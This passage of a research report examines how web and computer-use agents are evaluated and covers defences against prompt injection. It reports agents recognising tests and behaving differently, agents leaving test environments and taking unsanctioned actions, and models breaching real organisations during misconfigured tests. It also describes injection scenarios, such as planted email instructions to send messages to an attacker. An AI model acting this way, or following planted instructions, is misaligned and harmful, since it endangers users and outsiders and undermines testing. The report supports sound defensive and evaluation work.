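A developer could measure the gap directly by running the same harmless tasks, such as finding a hotel's check-in time, on a real site and its copy, and comparing the results task by task. This would be much stronger evidence than matching rankings. But it would not cover payments or messages, which are the actions developers most need a simulation to test.

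### Benchmarks on self-hosted and live sites

Researchers have long used self-hosted websites to make tests repeatable. WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, has 812 tasks on sites such as a shop and a discussion forum. In early tests, GPT-4 completed 14% of the tasks and people completed 78%. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that the current successor, WebArena-Verified, keeps the setting but uses audited tasks and answers, fixed versions of the data, and success checks that always give the same verdict on the same run.

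Self-hosting a website does not guarantee that a test is repeatable. *Web$hell* (2026) excluded 23 of WebArena-Verified's tasks because the necessary copy of Wikipedia could not be downloaded. Changes left on a site by one run can also affect the next. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) audited a related benchmark and found six successes that came from changes already present on the site.

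Recent scores on these sites are still modest. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks. In its best setting, with a structured memory, written guidance and a limit of 25 actions, it completed 38% of the tasks, based on automatic scoring corrected by human reviewers. Agents might score higher with one of the newer models now available, a different harness or a higher action limit.

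Tests on live websites avoid unrealistic copies, but the websites change. Yuan and colleagues report that nearly half the tasks in Mind2Web, drawn from 137 real sites, became outdated within two years. In WebVoyager, another live-web benchmark, 22% of the answers were not fixed. An agent with access to the live web may also find a benchmark's answers online, which a closed set of sites can prevent.

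Results depend heavily on which live sites testers choose and how they grade the agent. The agent Browser Use scored about 90% on WebVoyager's 15 sites, but 30% on a benchmark that covered 136 sites and used stricter human evaluation. These 2025 results are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

### Errors in automatic success checks

Many benchmarks use a program to check the agent's final answer, the page's address or the site's records. It can reject a correct result because the result is in an unexpected form. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 of these the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was broken, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. One rejected agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. Some live-web tasks had become impossible because a search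 engine no longer worked or required proof that the visitor was human.

The type of check affected how often verdicts were wrong. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks specific database records, but five among 23 on WebArena. These samples are small, but Gan and colleagues' larger review also found errors in WebArena's checks. Across four settings, 47 of 468 recorded failures (10%) were actually successes.

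Both teams reviewed only recorded failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Wrongly accepted failures matter more for assurance, and these audits provide no estimate of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for long computer tasks, gives an example of such a failure. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scoring program checks only the places along it, an agent can pass with a driving route.

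Language model judges can accept answers in many forms, but their accuracy depends on the task and on the evidence they receive. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a judge given the correct answer agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 runs. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge using screenshots, the action history and a list of key points agreed on 86% of 150 runs. It accepted seven failed runs and rejected 14 successful ones. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), an earlier comparison of judges on web tasks found that none was best everywhere.

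A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge's verdicts on a customer-service benchmark in the τ-bench family matched across repeated runs 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Benchmark errors could explain some of the disagreement, but rerunning the judge would not show whether its verdict or the benchmark's score was right.

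Judges' errors partly cancel out in an average success rate. In *StructAgent*, 21 mistakes in 150 runs changed the overall rate by only 4.7 percentage points. But when failures are rare, the errors don't cancel out. Suppose 30,000 test trips contain three severe failures, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 300 false alarms, so a developer who counted flags would overestimate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

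The judge could still save most of the reviewing time, since staff would check about 300 flagged trips instead of all 30,000. This works only if the judge also flags the three real failures. The developer could plant known failures among the trips to measure how often the judge misses them.

### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0, built by the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents work on a real desktop with 31 self-hosted services, including email, banking and team chat. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read a tutorial, match receipts with bank and email records, respond to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A simulated user answers from a limited set of facts. At the end, the success check compares the state of the computer and services with an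 average of 27 checkpoints.

Epoch AI distinguishes binary accuracy, the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint, from the partial score, the average share of checkpoints met per task. At launch, the best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on the shorter tasks of the original OSWorld.

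Later scores are much higher. Steel.dev maintains a list of results from several companies, and Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* gives both measures for GPT-5.5.

| Agent | Fully completed | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 46.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*; best result at launch |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Steel.dev; reported by Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
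| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Steel.dev; reported by OpenAI on a subset of tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev; reported by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading |

The test conditions differ too much for a precise ranking, but the full completion rate is far below the partial score wherever both are available. OpenAI compares Astra's partial score of 72.6% with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and a reader could easily mistake the 72.6% for a completion rate and greatly overestimate Astra.

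The two scores together also show that, on tasks they did not complete, Fable 5.1 earned an average of 62% of the credit and Opus 4.8 earned 43%. Partial credit helps engineers see where an agent goes wrong, but full completion is closer to what a user needs. For example, an expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong amount might meet most checkpoints and still have to be withdrawn.

Neither score measures harm. An agent that stops before sending anything may score lower than one that submits a false claim, which is a good reason for OSWorld 2.0 to report on safety separately.

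Long tasks are also expensive to test. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per task, so 30,000 tasks would cost about $470,000, more than four times the estimate based on airline conversations.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means an agent suspects it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. The test is then weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in ordinary use.

Google's engineers found several clues that led models to identify a site as a possible test, including test addresses and pages that seemed static or half-finished. According to Mediasat, the engineers originally specified each attack in the page's address, and models often detected it. They then moved this information to a part of the request that does not appear in the address. The engineers removed the clues they had found, but Google does not report how often its models still recognise a test.

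Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and never fails in those. If it fails at rate f when it does not recognise the test, the measured failure rate is:

(1 − r) × f

If r is 90%, the measured rate is a tenth of f. Completing 3,000 tests without a failure then provides as much evidence as completing 300 unrecognised ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The developer usually doesn't know r and so can't correct the result this way, but the calculation shows how much recognition could matter.

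Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse, because a model that believes nothing in the test is real may take risks it would avoid with a real bank account. Attackers can try to exploit this in live use. Mediasat reports that a hacking group repeatedly told an agent from Cursor, a maker of coding tools, that the malicious operations were only a simulation.

Developers can run the same scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs that it is a test and one with as few signs as possible. If the agent behaves differently, its ordinary test results probably depend on whether it recognises the test. If it behaves the same way, it may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither. The agent's written reasoning can also show that it suspects a test, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

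### When tests reach real systems

Testing on live systems removes some of these artificial clues but exposes outsiders to the agent's mistakes. A test that is not properly isolated can expose them by accident. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's July disclosure that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. A harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

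These were cybersecurity tests, so they do not indicate how often a browsing agent would do such things, but they show that developers need to verify that a test is isolated before starting it and keep monitoring its isolation. Agents can also leave a test environment during routine work. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, agents working on a simulated discussion forum went to the public internet in 1% to 2% of their steps.

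The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined 122 runs in which agents had internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, or 8% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. The 8% is not a rate for deployed products, because the institute had switched off the classifiers that screen for misuse, which might have blocked some of the actions.

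## Measuring resistance to prompt injection

The trip agent's developer can plant hostile text in a hotel review on a simulated website and measure how often the agent acts on it, which gives an attack success rate. Anthropic and OpenAI publish these rates for their new models, and the latest are far lower than those from early 2026. How meaningful a low rate is depends on what the testers counted and how good their attackers were.

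### What an attack success rate counts

A scenario combines a user's task, an environment such as an inbox, a place where the attacker can write, and a harmful goal, such as sending a file to an outside address. An attempt is one run of the agent with one version of the attack in place. Testers can count successes in two ways:

per-attempt rate = successful attempts / all attempts

per-scenario rate after k attempts = scenarios with at least one success in k attempts / all scenarios

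The same test can give very different success rates depending on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, a per-attempt rate of 0.56%. Those successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so the per-scenario rate was 32.5%. The per-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker can send only one email, and the per-scenario rate is more relevant when the attacker can keep trying.

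Testers also have to decide whether to attack the model alone or the whole product, including the filters and blocks its developer has added. They may replay a fixed set of attacks or let the attacker revise each one after it fails. They may count only the runs in which the agent reads the planted text, which raises the attack success rate by excluding runs in which the attack had no chance to work.

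How a test checks for success also affects the measured attack rate. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on injections worded exactly as they had appeared on live websites. In one test, another model judged that Sonnet 5 had followed the planted text on at least 19.7% of pages. In the other, an attack counted as successful only if a verifier confirmed that the agent had met the attacker's whole goal, and the rate was 2.05%. The two tests used different samples and set-ups, so the success check may not explain the whole difference.

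One model can have several accurate but incompatible figures, depending on how resistance is measured. In Anthropic's own browser test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attacks succeeded in 63% of cases.

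The ranking of models can change with the test used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's success rates for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, the order was reversed, with success rates after 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

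### Anthropic's figures by surface

Anthropic publishes separate attack success rates for different surfaces, the kinds of environment in which an agent works. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used for this surface in July, so one scenario probably changes the result by about seven percentage points.

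The Opus 5 system card compares Opus 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Both models used extended thinking.

| Surface and attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
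| Graphical interface, 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted prompt injection attacks much better than Opus 4.8 on every surface. Comparisons with Opus 4.6 are less reliable. The attack success rate in coding was 0% for Opus 4.6 and 7.03% for Opus 4.8, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios could easily explain the increase, so the rates alone are not enough to tell whether the model got worse.

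A developer also can't use a good result on one surface to predict the result on another. Without safeguards, prompt injections against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser. A company that chose the model for a browsing agent because of its coding result would greatly underestimate the risk.

The safeguards also differ by surface. For coding and graphical interfaces, Anthropic tested probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser, it tested auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Auto mode cut the number of scenarios in which attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded from 81 to one, whereas probes gave it little protection in the graphical interface. Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode independently. The layers act at different points, but their failures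 aren't necessarily statistically independent, because an attacker who can test against both may find an attack that passes both.

Another weakness of the coding result is that Anthropic optimised its attacker against earlier models and then used it on the new ones. An attacker with time to work on Opus 5 itself might do better.

### What no successes in 129 scenarios can establish

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n bound, the true per-scenario rate could be as high as 3/129, or about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The bound counts scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, which would give 0.23%, because the ten attempts on each scenario are not independent. Opus 4.8 failed in one scenario with auto mode on, which gives an upper bound of about 3.7%. The browser test therefore provides no good evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Opus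 4.8 with auto mode on.

The scenarios are also not a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, as the 2.3% figure requires. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, and the attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The test is therefore far harsher than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack, but it can't represent methods the red-teamers had not thought of. A careful claim would be that, with auto mode on and up to ten attempts by attackers like these, at most 2.3% of scenarios like these would end in a successful attack.

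Anthropic's results do not show how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked. A safeguard that stopped every action would also score zero, so the trip agent's developer would need to measure completed bookings alongside blocked attacks.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If each attempt succeeded with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

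1 − (1 − p)^k

On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. The formula gives about 3.0% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Rounding can't account for the gap, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. For models that are easier to attack, the formula overestimates the rate by more.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Reported |
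|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula overshoots because scenarios differ in difficulty. If a model resists every attack in one scenario but is weak in another, extra attempts achieve nothing in the first and mostly repeat a success in the second. Opus 5's results in the graphical interface are an extreme case. Without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time in the weak scenario and never in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% describes neither group well.

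An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The Gray Swan figures don't include this effect, since the benchmark draws on 1,130 attacks collected beforehand. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using a single-attempt success rate, and has to measure it by letting a test attacker keep trying.

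### What OpenAI, Google and independent testers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI averages over queries to the model, so the figures are closer to a per-attempt rate than to a per-scenario one.

Astra's 0.21% is not directly comparable to Opus 5's 0.2% on Gray Swan's benchmark, because the two tests used different attackers, scenarios and units. OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red, a model it built to find attacks automatically. It also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks, so part of Astra's improvement may be limited to the kinds of attacks GPT-Red produces. OpenAI checked for this in its tests of jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from the model, by including attackers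 it had kept out of training. It does not mention such a check in its description of the internal prompt injection tests.

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. OpenAI had human red-teamers and an automated attacker, GPT-Red, attack the older GPT-5.1 in the same new scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Testing with those humans alone would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly robust. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks, so the best available attacker may have changed within months.

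In a February 2026 comparison, VentureBeat reported that Google claimed in Gemini 3's model card that the model was more resistant than earlier ones, but gave no absolute attack success rates by surface or number of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores without either breakdown.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark is the best basis in these documents for comparing models from different developers. The firm built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It consists of 28 scenarios involving irreversible harms, such as deleted data or unwanted payments. Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model from outside Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have included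 safeguards, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because the benchmark's attacks came from a competition in which participants had attacked that model.

### Fixed benchmarks overstate defences

Fixed attacks are useful for comparing versions of an agent, but they become easier to resist as developers get used to them. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and OpenAI has retired two of its own tests, because recent models scored near the maximum.

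Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to measure how much testing with fixed attacks misses. They tested ten defences, first with a standard fixed attack and then with an automated attacker that revised its attempts over six rounds. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded and had no access to the model's internal workings or the defence.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. The share let through rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for another filter, DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for ProtectAI. The increase was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, where PIGuard's rate rose from 0% to 4.6%. A low rate against fixed attacks may also have little to do with the defence. The fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model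 would have looked effective.

Adaptive attacks also differ in strength. With the same number of attempts, AutoDojo had a 28.0% success rate against PIGuard, while the best earlier adaptive attack had 18.1%. A report that a defence was tested against adaptive attacks is therefore incomplete unless it includes the attacker's method, budget and knowledge of the defence.

Defences often stopped agents from completing ordinary tasks. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of these tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half on every model, because they removed harmless content that the agents needed. Defences that restrict what the agent may do, instead of trying to recognise attacks, generally performed better, though some also prevented agents from completing many tasks.

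Action-open requests, which leave the choice of action to the content the agent reads, were the most vulnerable. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of these tasks with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more specific kinds. Filters did not remove the difference once the attacker adapted. With PIGuard, the adapted attack succeeded on 54.2% of action-open tasks and 17.3% of fully specified ones. Filters flag text that reads like an instruction, but the legitimate content in action-open tasks also consists of instructions.

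For the trip agent, an average over many kinds of request could therefore hide the risk. The developer should report separate rates for requests like "tell my colleagues" and "deal with whatever the organisers have emailed", because the second leaves more to strangers' content. The figures in AutoDojo probably do not carry over to current agents, since the main results come from small or older models. The ordering of request types is more likely to last, because it follows from how much the user delegates.

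### Real injections, before and after revision

BrowseSafe++ brings the comparison closer to real browsing because Chen and colleagues built it mainly from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of them work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. The data set pairs each of 38,675 attacked pages with a clean copy, and 32,187 of the injections came from live websites.

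Seven models each attempted 1,024 tasks on pages containing prompt injections. The injections, used as they were found, achieved their goals on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise each injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five.

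Sonnet 5 had been the most robust model without safeguards in Anthropic's browser test, with a per-attempt rate of 0.93% and successful attacks in nine of 129 scenarios. Part of the difference comes from allowing 64 attempts instead of ten, and part comes from the attackers' goals. Chen and colleagues also count attacks that only affect the agent's answer, such as by changing a recommendation. When the goal required the agent to change something, Sonnet 5's rate was 7.90% and GPT-5.5's was 28.52%. These lower figures better indicate the risk of unwanted payments and messages, though a corrupted answer can still do harm, such as by sending the trip agent's user to an overpriced hotel. The tests covered the models and not the products built on them, so they do not show how well auto mode would have resisted the attacks.

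Chen and colleagues also tested how well models detect injections when given no other task. Given pages as HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks but wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4.0% of clean pages but caught about 80% of attacks. If a trip involves 20 clean pages and errors are independent, Astra would raise at least one false alarm on about 95% of trips and Opus 5.5 on about 56%. A small detector trained on BrowseSafe++ wrongly flagged only 1.35% of clean pages, but its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages.

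A model that can detect an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. Developers therefore can't infer from a good detection score that an agent will resist the attacks it can detect.

### How common injections are on the web

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed when an agent encounters them. It is not the probability of a breach in live use, a distinction TechRepublic makes about OpenAI's figures. To estimate that probability, a developer would also need to know how often agents encounter attacks.

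*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public crawl from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. Manual checks confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. About eight pages in a million had a confirmed injection. At that rate, an agent reading 20 random pages per task would meet an injection about once in 6,200 tasks.

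About four-fifths of these injections came from the site's own operator, and many were not attempts to steal from anyone. In a slightly larger collection of 15,387 cases, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, the models complied with the injections at most 8% of the time. Compliance was highest among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

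The true frequency is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses injections with other wording, and a public crawl doesn't include inboxes or pages behind a login. The average is also a poor guide to the risk for anyone an attacker has singled out, because a criminal who wants to reach the trip agent can email its user directly.

### Whether the problem is nearly solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the optimistic reading of these figures, though it notes that the zero result depends on auto mode. On this view, prompt injection is becoming a residual risk that companies can manage like fraud or spam. Rates have fallen on several surfaces and at more than one company. Anthropic adds that its tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can optimise against the test scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know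 the target's exact setup, and each failed attempt increases the chance of detection.

On a pessimistic reading, the figures measure resistance only to attackers the developers already know. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct attack, in which the attacker is the user, that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Its success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. Developers can therefore respond once they know about a method, but tests against older methods could not have revealed how exposed GPT-5.1 was to this one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. When Anthropic reported the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5, it called the problem far from solved and said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

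The falls in attack success rates are real, since Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 against the same attackers, and Gray Swan's external benchmark also shows an improvement. They support the claim that known attacks now take more effort and fail more often, but they do not establish a fixed upper limit on the success of new attacks. BrowseSafe++ shows how quickly a low rate can rise once an attacker adapts. Tests of the complete product by attackers whom the developer did not help choose or train would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic used to report a live bug bounty in which outsiders attacked its latest model, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the system card.

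Scale also limits how much of this risk companies can accept as residual. If 100,000 agents read a page with planted text and the attack works 0.2% of the time, it affects 200 users on average. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a bad hotel recommendation, but not if it is an emptied bank account. The developer therefore needs a defence for the trip agent's payments that still works when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

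## Security guarantees from tracking information flow

Information-flow control lets a harness block a payment requested by a hijacked model by tracking whether a stranger's text influenced the request. The harness labels data by trustworthiness and permitted readers, carries the labels through every step of a run, and blocks actions that would break rules on those labels. Ordinary program code checks the rules, so an attacker can't change the result by rewording the attack.

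### Labelling data

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, or, in more detailed versions, lists who may read it.

When an agent combines data, the result takes the strictest trust label and the strictest confidentiality label among the inputs. It is trusted only if every input is trusted, and only those who may read every input may read it. Suppose the trip agent compares a bank balance that only the user may see with a fare from a public web page. Only the user may read the comparison, and the comparison is untrusted if the page is untrusted.

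The harness can't determine which of the texts a model has read shaped its output, so it treats everything in the model's context (all the text currently in its input) as having influenced whatever the model writes next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once that email is in the context, the harness blocks mail to outside addresses, whether or not the instruction has influenced the model.

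This rule is safe but very restrictive. The trip agent has to read email to find out when the conference is, and after that it could not book anything. The rule also requires trusting the user's request, so it suits the trip agent but not the refund agent.

### Separating planning from reading

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to an isolated model with no tools. The harness stores the text in variables that the planner refers to by name. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the planner can decide to open the file, extract the payee and amount, and make the payment without seeing the file's contents, so a sentence planted in the bill can't add a step to the plan.

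It could still change the payee, so later designs add labels to the two models. Current systems mostly descend from CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before it reads any data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. CaMeL's payment policy requires the recipient to come only from the user and to be allowed to see every detail of the payment. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this policy blocks a legitimate request to pay a bill if the payee's details are in an emailed invoice. It also points out that an attacker can inflate an amount that the agent looks up online, because the policy doesn't check where the amount came from.

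FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible. Its planner chooses each step as it goes, and the harness hides a tool's result only if reading it would make the context's label stricter. The planner can query the isolated model and require the answer in a fixed format, which leaves little room for planted instructions. It can also read a hidden value directly, which makes the context's label stricter.

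The two-model design works best when the planner doesn't need to read the hidden data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contains. Other tasks, such as working through a to-do list, are data-dependent.

FIDES and CaMeL both did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks that agents carry out with tools such as email and banking. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. When the harness enforced those policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens.

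### Why browsing breaks these designs

CaMeL and FIDES assume that data arrives with labels, or with enough information to work them out, such as the sender and recipients in an email's headers. Both systems also assume that each tool has one known effect, such as sending a message. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that a web browser meets neither condition.

A shop's page may contain the shop's own prices, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card, all from the same address. If the harness labels the whole page as trusted, a planted review can trigger a purchase, but if it labels the page as untrusted, the user has to approve every purchase. *Prismata* (2026) also considers labels for whole domains too coarse for an agentic browser, partly because a hijacked agent can leak data without leaving the site, by sending a direct message or posting a public review.

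The effect of a click depends on the page's scripts and the site's servers, so the harness can't reliably predict it.

Plans also change during a run. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to plot last week's sales, but the billing service has retired the address the agent planned to call. A useful agent would read the new documentation and change its plan, but one with a fixed plan repeats the failed call. A developer could write branches for expected errors, but not for every possible error. An attacker who controls the page may also be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

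### The same-origin policy

Browsers already keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which prevents a script running on one origin from reading data from another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page have different origins. The policy stops a malicious page open in one tab from reading the user's bank balance in another.

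The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but not people who copy and paste. A browser agent can do the same copying automatically. It reads a page, keeps the contents in its history and can later type them into a page from another origin. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all five agentic browsers tested sometimes carried private data across origins without authorisation. This could happen without an attack. For example, an agent asked to write a summary of a page into a text box may include private contents from a frame that belongs to another site.

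Wang and colleagues also built SOPGuard, which restores the same-origin policy for agents. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin to another. It eliminated violations in their tests and increased running time by 2% to 6%.

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the policy is neither sufficient nor necessary for protecting users, citing two cases from their tests. In the first, a private message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. In the second, the agent had to check a discount on a deals site against the regular price on a shopping search engine, which required copying the product's name from one site to the other.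 SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs of this harmless task.

The trip agent would run into both problems. It has to copy flight times from the airline to the calendar, which crosses origins. But it could email the user's salary to a stranger without leaving the webmail site.

### How SPIDES works

SPIDES (October 2026), by Zverev and colleagues at Microsoft and two European research institutes, adapts information-flow control to browsers. It labels individual elements of a page instead of whole sites. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and is assumed to have accounts only on those. The operators add two attributes to the page's code, one marking whether an element is trusted and the other marking who may read it. A shop, for example, would mark its reviews as untrusted and allow only the user and the shop to read the saved payment card. An unlabelled element takes the label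 of the nearest labelled element that contains it, or counts as trusted and public if there is none. SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as untrusted and public, regardless of the operator's labels.

The agent reads pages as structured text rather than as images. The harness keeps a label for the agent's context, which starts as trusted and public, and replaces part of a page with a variable if either of these conditions holds:

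- the context is trusted and the content is untrusted
- someone who may read the context may not read the content.

The agent can either pass a hidden variable to an isolated model, whose answer becomes another hidden variable, or reveal its value in the agent's own context. Revealing untrusted text makes the context untrusted, and revealing private data limits the context's permitted readers to those who may also read that data. The context's label never becomes less strict during the run.

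SPIDES assumes that any click on a listed site might use the authority of the user's account, instead of trying to predict what the click will do.

| Action | Allowed without approval if |
|---|---|
| Reading the page, waiting, switching tabs | Always |
| Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a listed site | The context and everything the agent passes along are trusted |
| The same actions on an unlisted site | The context and everything passed along are trusted, or the site may read all of the data involved |
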